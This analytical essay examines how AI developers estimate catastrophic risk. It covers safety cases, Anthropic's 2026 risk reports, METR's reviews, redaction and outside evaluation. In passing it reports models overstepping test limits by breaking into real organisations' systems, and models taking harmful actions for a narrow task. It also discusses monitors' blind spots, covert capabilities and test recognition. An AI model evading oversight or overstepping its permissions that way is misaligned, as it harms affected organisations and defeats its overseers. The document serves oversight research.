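| Sixteen respondents | Sixty, drawn at random from staff who have used the model for two weeks | Partly |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Nothing | No |
| A question about full automation only | Nothing | No |

Writing the decision rule would have exposed the worst fault before the survey went out. A rule such as "a rule-out needs answers below 5%" can't be applied to a question whose lowest answer is "under 50%".

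Surveying more staff would reduce sampling error. If 16 staff drawn at random had all ruled the ability out, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With 60 staff, the figure is about 5%. But a larger sample would not correct a mistake about the model that the whole company shares.

Under this plan, Anthropic might well not have ruled out the threshold. Five of the 16 first answers (31%) were at 50% or above, far more than the one in ten the plan allows. A fair clarification sent to everyone might have lowered most of those five, but the other 11 respondents would also have had to give a percentage, and some of their answers might have been well above 5%. Without ruling out the threshold, Anthropic would have had to act as though the model had crossed AI R&D-4 and write its affirmative case.

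Since METR later agreed that the risk was very low, this would probably have been a false alarm. It would have required little extra work, because Anthropic was publishing a sabotage risk report that day anyway. The plan would also have left a record of how staff opinion changed between models, which would be useful now that the threshold is gone.

The survey's question was flawed, and no plan for the survey could have fixed that. By October, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, even though AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. In the spring, METR had accused Anthropic of missing this possibility. Even if a thousand well-informed people had correctly told Anthropic that AI could not replace a junior researcher, it would have had no warning of the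 acceleration.

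## Safety cases and risk that depends on the safeguards

Anthropic surveyed its staff only about what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, but for many harms, capability is only part of the risk. A model might be able to sabotage its developer's research and still pose little risk, because somebody would notice or because the model has no tendency to try. Any estimate that relies on such reasons requires knowing which safeguards will be in place, which complicates a proposal to settle the estimate before choosing the safeguards.

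### Claim, argument and evidence

AI developers have borrowed the safety case from other industries to argue that a model is safe with its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a similar rule, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels.

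Suppose the company in the biology example had run a much larger trial and found that the model gave novices almost no help. It could then claim that releasing the model would not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. The trial is the evidence for this claim, and the argument connecting them is that laboratory work is what stops novices, the exercise resembles that work, the volunteers resemble the likely attackers, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence. Even if the trial were flawless, the case could fail if real attackers get past the laboratory work in some way the exercise left out. Critics can find the weak step more easily when the argument is laid out like this.

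The usual top claim of a safety case, that the system is "acceptably safe", is a problem for anyone who wants to separate estimates from decisions. It combines an estimate of the residual risk with the decision to accept that risk, so the people writing the case know from the start which answer they need on both.

### Which arguments depend on the safeguards

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures may be strong enough to prevent one, or the model may be trustworthy enough not to cause one although it could. (They add deference to credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than today's.)

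| Argument | Typical evidence | Effect of changing the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harm | Tests of the unprotected model | None |
| Safeguards would stop it | Attacks on the protected model | Can overturn the argument |
| The model would not try | Its behaviour in tests, and how the developer trained it | Can overturn the argument |

An evaluator can judge inability without knowing anything about safeguards. If novices with an unprotected model do no better than novices with a search engine, the cost of a classifier doesn't change that result.

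To argue that safeguards make a model safe, a company has to specify which filter it will use, who will get access and what staff will monitor. The outside team that attacked the protected biology model for three weeks was testing the classifier at least as much as the model.

The tendencies in the last row also depend on the safeguards, though less obviously, because a developer produces them by training the model, and that training is one of the safeguards. The developer can test the model with a classifier switched off, or test a version without refusal training, but it cannot remove everything that shaped the model's behaviour and still have the same model. Behaviour may also change with oversight, so any estimate of what the model would do assumes some level of oversight.

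As models improve, developers lose the argument from inability and have to rely on the other two. This is already happening. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to draw on trends and on information from Anthropic to reach that conclusion.

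### The Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, objected to the whole safety case approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away the rest. This confirmation bias affects even people who have nothing to gain from the answer. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways a system could cause harm. She also complained that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them and hardly any examined whether they worked.

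Her best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The design flaws that made this possible were introduced between 1969 and 1989.

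BAE Systems wrote a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. By Haddon-Cave's account, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work although its task leader had not read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

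This is good evidence that a safety case can reassure people without making anything safer, but weaker evidence for Leveson's explanation. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence and cynicism, which could ruin a hazard analysis just as easily, and nobody knows what the same people would have found if asked to prove the aircraft dangerous. But it was confirmation bias to assume that three decades of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe, when it had been flying with the flaw all that time.

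Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter, written by people who knew the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases".

### Arguing against the claim

One way to answer Leveson's objection is to start from the hazard. The evaluators in the biology example would write down "this model lets a novice make a weapon" and try hard to prove it. If they failed after a serious effort, they would have better evidence of safety than if they had set out to collect reassuring results. Failure after a weak effort would show very little, for the same reason that five failed attempts at a task show very little.

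Authors can also list the doubts that would defeat each claim if true. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters, and in one method, eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows only as authors rule out its defeaters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried a related method on an example argument that an AI model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so improved the argument, and they proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

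Clymer and colleagues suggested that a separate group write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous, so that decision-makers can read it alongside the developer's safety case. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) uses a red team to challenge the safeguards in an experiment. Its hypothetical developer worries that an AI agent working inside the company will leak sensitive data. The red team deliberately builds a model to leak the data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop that model. The developer then has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that it has extrapolated cautiously from the test results.

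That design fits well with separating estimates from decisions. The developer assumes the worst about the model's tendencies, so nobody has to judge whether the model can be trusted, and optimism about it can't make the safeguards look better than they are. The drawback is that a company may find its safeguards inadequate against a model that behaves worse than any it is likely to deploy.

### A report with no required conclusion

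These papers describe invented companies. The closest thing to a real trial is a series of reports by Anthropic. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4, as practice for the affirmative case that the company's policy might later require. They called it a "risk report" because they were not arguing that the company had achieved a level of risk set in advance. They put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible".

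A risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still be a good report, whereas a safety case that reaches that conclusion has failed, and the people writing it will probably keep working on it until it succeeds.

METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's claims about alignment reviewed the pilot, and both saw evidence that the public did not. Both accepted the rating but doubted some of the arguments for it. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led to substantial changes to their threat models and to changes in training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

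Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on that model in March 2026 and disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for dangerous tendencies, would catch problems in a model that can often tell when it is being tested. By then Anthropic had sent METR a revised report, which METR also reviewed.

So there is fair evidence that hostile reviewers improve the argument, but none yet that they change the rating, since in these two reviews they ended up agreeing with it. The ratings may have been right. But if reviewers reject part of the argument for a rating and still agree with the rating, it must rest on something else, and METR's next review made clearer what that was.

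### The August 2026 misalignment assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the most elaborate argument of this kind so far. Its section on misalignment covers models that act against their developer's intentions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model with wide access inside an organisation might alter the results of safety research or leave hidden flaws in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic lists eight such pathways to catastrophe. It assessed Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased system that was slightly more capable overall, as they stood on 15 July.

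Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment it has not found, and divides the latter into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in narrow circumstances. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic supports the result with eight claims.

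| Claim | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Tendencies |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Tendencies |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Tendencies, and partly capability |
| 5. Harm from known and context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
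| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness of the eight pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | People's motives, and safeguards |

An evaluator can't settle Claim 1 without considering safeguards, so it isn't quite an argument from inability. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on, and whether a model can do this depends on how good the oversight is. If Anthropic halved its monitoring, Claim 1 would become less likely to be true even though the model had not changed.

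Claim 1 also supports most of the others. Anthropic bases its view that severe misalignment is unlikely partly on not having seen any, which is sound only if models could not have hidden it. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. It assumes a 90% chance that a model cannot evade oversight. If it cannot, the tests were informative, the chance of hidden misalignment is only 1 in 1,000, and safeguards would prevent 95% of the harm. If it can, the tests were less informative, the chance of hidden misalignment is 1 in 100, and safeguards would prevent only 10% of the harm. The overall chance of misalignment that causes harm is then about 1 in 1,060 (0.9 × 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9).

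An assessor who judged each factor separately would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost four, because tests and safeguards tend to fail together. They would multiply the average chance of hidden misalignment, 0.0019, by the average fraction of harm that gets through, 0.135, and get about 1 in 3,900. With these numbers, about 95% of the risk comes from the one case in ten in which Claim 1 is false.

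Claim 5 has a similar weakness. Anthropic argues that a model causing harm through internal use would probably have to make many attempts, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 96%. But if every attempt falls into the same blind spot in the monitoring, making more attempts doesn't raise the chance of detection.

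Mowshowitz accepted Claim 1 for current models but had more trouble with the later claims. He rejected Claim 6, arguing that pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have been mitigated if nobody has detected it. He objected to Claim 7 because dealing with eight listed dangers gives little assurance about a ninth that nobody listed. Anthropic had recorded several doubts of its own, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged, and recording defeaters does little good if they don't affect the result.

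All eight claims are also reassuring. Anthropic didn't have to reach a particular conclusion, but it still structured its argument like a safety case, with no section making the best case that Model 2 was dangerous. The closest it came was including a review of the assessment by Claude itself. According to Mowshowitz, this review raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment. The objection is useful, but Claude was an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment was about whether to trust Claude.

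### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in its February *Risk Report* (2026). In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it still rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic thought its claims about the eight pathways supported "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) traced the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks before publishing the report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems three times during tests of their hacking ability. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

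The incidents bear on two parts of the argument, the models' tendencies and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. As for the safeguards, the company failed to notice the three incidents for months, and found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts after similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

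Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that this search also missed a set of transcripts and, with them, a fourth incident from January. The company found that incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents occurred in tests on an outside partner's systems, while Claim 5 mainly concerns internal work, so they don't refute the claim, but they make it harder to assume that somebody would notice.

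Anthropic cautiously raised the rating even though its own argument pointed to the lower one. This fits Holden Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when a finding has few consequences. A less flattering reading is that Anthropic had little choice. Mowshowitz pointed out that it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" in Claim 8, so the total could hardly be "very low", whatever happened in the tests.

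A single word can't show which part of the risk estimate changed. The models might have become more capable, their tendencies might have looked worse, or Anthropic might have become somewhat less confident in its monitoring. Each of these changes would call for a different response.

### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

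Anthropic and METR therefore gave the same rating for different reasons. METR gave much less credit to the parts of the argument about tendencies and safeguards, so an outsider who read only the ratings would wrongly conclude that both organisations had checked the same argument and found it sound. Anthropic will need those parts when its models can do more, and METR had already been unable to put an upper bound on Mythos 5 by testing alone. If the risk is low because capability is limited, the rating should rise with each stronger model until the evidence for those parts improves.

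METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so public readers were likely to overestimate the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. In a lightweight review, reviewers can show that an argument has gaps more easily than they can establish the true level of risk, so their criticism of the report deserves more confidence than their agreement with its rating.

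Others had also relied on limited capability. Anthropic (2025) had found its evidence most reassuring about harms that require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection. A post from Redwood Research questioned how much Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview could show, but argued that such assessments were not yet critical because models at that level of capability seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

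### Two estimates, and the credit for each safeguard

The developer can publish one estimate without safeguards and another with them, even though it can't keep safeguards out of the estimate altogether. Collman and colleagues wanted frameworks to lead to calibrated estimates before and after safeguards, for known and unknown dangers. They examined five companies' frameworks and found that none did this. Anthropic partly separated the two in its February report by describing the model's abilities and behaviour first and most of the safeguards later, but it gave a single rating at the end.

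Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company uses AI agents for its own research. Its assessors estimate a 1 in 100 chance that an agent attempts serious sabotage in a given year, and a 30% chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody were checking. Without safeguards, the yearly risk of successful sabotage is 30 in 10,000. The company has a monitor that blocks 80% of attempts and human reviewers who catch 75% of the attempts they see.

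| Safeguards in place | Chance of successful sabotage in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 30 in 10,000 |
| Monitor only | 6 in 10,000 |
| Reviewers only | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| Both, each checking everything independently | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Both, but the monitor only raises alarms, which reviewers must confirm | 12 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the safeguards stop an attempt only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer then agrees, which happens 60% of the time. The company might prefer this arrangement because it produces fewer false alarms, but the risk is eight times as high as with two independent checks. So the company has to explain how the safeguards work together, as well as publish a success rate for each one.

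A company can state the credit simply by giving the risk with each safeguard removed in turn. With two independent checks, removing the monitor raises the risk from 1.5 to 7.5 in 10,000, and removing the reviewers raises it to 6 in 10,000. These figures show an executive who wants to cut the reviewers' budget how much the reviewers reduce the risk, and they give an outsider who distrusts the monitor the company's estimate without it.

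Developers need a convention for how to treat training in these estimates, because nobody can cleanly remove its effects from a model. For misuse, a developer can base the first estimate on a version of the model without refusal training. For misalignment, it can treat the trained model as the starting point and also publish the chance that sabotage would succeed if the model attempted it. In the example, this chance is 30% without safeguards and 1.5% with both independent checks. These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's tendencies, so a sceptic can substitute their own estimate of how likely an attempt is.

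The order of work fits the proposal fairly well. Assessors finish the first estimate under fixed rules before executives choose the safeguards. The company writes its plan for testing the safeguards before testing begins, and ideally assigns the testing to people who did not choose them. Executives may add or drop safeguards in response, but each change requires a new second estimate and does not alter the first. For misalignment, the first estimate will still need an assumption about how the model behaves when it is not monitored, and the company should state this assumption.

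Quantifying safeguards is most realistic for misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that measures how much effort a red team needs to get past its safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter. For misalignment, the inputs are mostly expert guesses, and a figure such as 1.5 in 10,000 could make them look like measurements. Collman and colleagues would publish even a guess, because critics can challenge it. A range, or even a grade such as "moderate without safeguards, low with them", would serve much of the same purpose.

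Companies could publish the overall credit they give monitoring in their risk estimates and show the details only to reviewers, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it. If Anthropic had done this in August, readers would have known how much its "low" risk estimate depended on monitoring, and METR could have said in October how much of that credit it would take away.

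## Who makes the estimate: internal teams, outside reviewers and the law

Even when a developer sets every test and pass mark in advance, the people who apply them may have a conflict of interest. The people who estimate a model's risks usually work for executives who want to release it. Separating the roles means giving the estimate to someone who doesn't choose or pay for the safeguards. A developer can partly separate them within its own staff or bring in outside reviewers, and a government can require either.

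### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, in-house specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also consults some outside experts. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of the policy, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what Anthropic does with the model.

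The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so would probably judge whether the role was "major".

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, approves releases and receives reports of breaches. In the biology example, the same person could propose the 15-point mark, decide what counted as reaching it, and help decide whether the model had reached it. Anthropic has some protection against this. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer's conduct go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report and can object if the public version leaves out something important.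 Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance could see the unredacted report, but Anthropic narrowed the group because it thought some of the evidence might be too sensitive to share that widely.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. That check doesn't cover whether the company's risk estimates were right.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but it can't block a release. The company's leadership has the final say, including on whether to accept the residual risk, and can act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decision.

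European law adds another layer of oversight. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, the legal provider of its models in the EU, oversees severe risks there. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If it published those conditions for every model, outsiders could watch for them.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its February 2025 framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the company's response once a model reached an alert threshold.

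It makes sense for senior executives to accept the residual risk, because someone has to be accountable for it. The problem at Anthropic is that the two executives who accept the risk can also send the estimate back. A company could instead have its lead assessor sign the estimate and let executives who disagree publish their reasons beside it. The executives could still release the model, but readers would see that they had overruled the assessor.

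### The terms of an outside review

An outside reviewer has no direct reason to shade the estimate downwards, unless she needs the company's money or its permission to continue.

METR has largely avoided depending on AI companies for money. It is funded by donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so offending a company probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But it does accept free tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of their models), and it needs access to models and internal documents that only the developers can give. A developer that disliked a review could withhold the tokens or the access next time.

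Anthropic's policy limits who can conduct a full external review. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The individual reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice, which makes it harder for executives to pick a reviewer they expect to be lenient. The policy's minimum list of conflicts doesn't mention reviewers who hope to work at Anthropic in the future.

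The company promises such a review only if it has concluded that a model in the Risk Report is past its AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can declare the second condition met. The first condition depends on the finding a reviewer would most want to check, so a developer that underestimates its model also avoids having to get that estimate reviewed.

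This nearly mattered in August, when Anthropic reported an acceleration below the threshold while privately thinking it might be above. By its own published account, Anthropic didn't have to let anyone review the report, but it had METR review parts of it. The trust can now also demand a review of any Risk Report, which is probably a better rule because it doesn't depend on the company's finding.

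In a full review, the outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, with only the redactions that the law requires. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They have to keep confidential information secret, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions. The chief executive has already approved the report by then, so the reviewers can't influence that first decision. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board sees the report.

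So far, outside reviews have come out months after the date a report covers. The August report described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its two reviews 97 and 113 days after that date. A review that late can improve the next report, but it can't prevent any harm the models caused in the meantime.

A company's power to block publication also affects what readers can learn from the reviews that are published. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews of a company's models, and four are critical. If the company quietly blocks two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, and only a quarter of them are critical. Readers will think better of the company than they should, even though every published review is honest. If reviewers may announce that the company blocked their reviews, readers will know that two are missing and can take that into account.

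### How METR's terms changed

METR's first review of this kind at Anthropic was a pilot in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents and both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, answered written questions, and let METR interview staff. METR was pleased with the exercise but warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

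backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a second pilot, in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish. METR could therefore compare the companies using evidence that none of them would have released alone, but each company could block publication of its most embarrassing evidence.

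METR's spring reviews of Anthropic's reports relied on similar material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal critique of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI research was speeding up, and the questions from the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report.

METR handled the corrections to Anthropic's report well. Anthropic planned to amend the report in response to the criticism, so METR (2026) published one review of the original version and another that accounted for the expected changes. It told readers to rely on the first. If METR had published only the second, outsiders could not have seen how weak the original argument was.

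Under these older arrangements, Anthropic could veto the October review of its misalignment assessment or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led only to minor changes, mostly of wording. These terms were weaker than those Anthropic's policy promises for a full external review, apparently because this was not one. The veto power may have done no harm here, but reviewers who know that a company can block their work may write more cautiously.

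On 15 October, while that review was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had received company equipment and a place to work. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, said that they could use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic had no veto over the published analysis. The company could still require METR to redact some sensitive details.

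| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve which non-public evidence appeared |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, over 11 weeks | Redact any non-public information |

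Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is a less obvious choice for an independent evaluator because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. It could survive without Anthropic, but it profits from Claude's success.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, was the first big test of the closer access. The team had started on 12 August, two months before the announcement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, took no payment, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and internal AI use.

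Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but says that Anthropic cut "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" supporting them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

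Readers can examine METR's analysis of the benchmark index, which suggested that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Those who distrust benchmarks have much less to go on. Much of the hidden evidence was open to interpretation, so it would have helped to have other people examine it. Without seeing it, readers can't tell whether METR was too cautious or too credulous about AI speeding up research.

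Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. If a race between developers is dangerous, withholding the information could protect the public as well as Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more to the company. The terms still let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and warn readers about the missing evidence. Anthropic could have blocked both under the older terms.

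Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

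Byrne (2026) answered the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a good reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right in principle, although a committee may be more likely to leak than six evaluators, and its members would need expert help to interpret the data. Alternatively, a second technical organisation could read everything METR read and report publicly whether it reached the same conclusions. Competitors would learn little from this, and readers would no longer have to rely on a single group's judgment.

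### What the law requires

A law could set the method for estimating risk, or require an independent party to apply it. Most existing laws instead require developers to publish their own method.

The EU's *Code of Practice* goes furthest in prescribing the order of the work. A developer identifies the severe risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable under criteria it has already set. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. So a developer has to produce an estimate before it can justify a release. But the Code lets the same people do every step, and they may know from the start which safeguards would be expensive. The Code sets general standards for the tests but lets the developer define the levels of risk and decide which are acceptable.

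The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code, but the framework says only that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts. OpenAI may do more in practice, but readers of the framework could easily think that outside evaluation is optional.

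California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set and assess capability thresholds, choose safeguards and use third parties. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of the risk assessment and the extent to which outsiders took part, though the law doesn't require any outside involvement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

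The law penalises a developer for departing from its published method, which gives the developer a reason to publish a vague one. A promise to use "holistic judgment" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to treat 15 points as crossing a threshold. The law may also not enforce the better-known frameworks. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its document for California, and Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

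New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. As passed in June 2025, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped this rule, which would have limited the risks developers could accept but not how they estimated them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office some power to oversee developers' disclosures.

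Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would change who makes the estimate. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

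| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the method | Must outsiders take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU *Code of Practice* | In use by companies that signed | The developer, within a set order of steps | Yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, which must publish and follow it | No, but it must disclose their part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer, much as in California | No |
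| Federal proposals | None enacted | A regulator would have a say | Yes, through government evaluations |

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge like this gives outsiders access, but the terms of that access matter at least as much, and the companies can still negotiate them.

A government evaluator wouldn't need a company's permission, so the company couldn't shut her out after a bad report. She could still be wrong, and the government might have its own reasons to want a particular finding, such as keeping up with China. For example, critics accused American chemical regulators of fitting estimates to decisions. Government evaluators would need fixed procedures for the same reason company evaluators do.

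### Objections to relying on outsiders

The Red Book committee refused to recommend a separate organisation for chemical risk assessment, partly because assessors need to talk to the people who make decisions. That need is acute for AI evaluators, who may not know how a company will deploy its model, which internal tools make it more capable, or what the monitoring misses. METR's October reviewers, for example, had only Anthropic's report to work from.

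Embedding outsiders in the company mostly solves this problem, but it creates others. Outsiders who share an office and secrets with a company's risk team will get to know and like them, and may come to share their assumptions. Outsiders with deep access are also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but its staff can now see much more at Anthropic.

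A good evaluator needs more than access. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on the importance of expertise and repeatable tests. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

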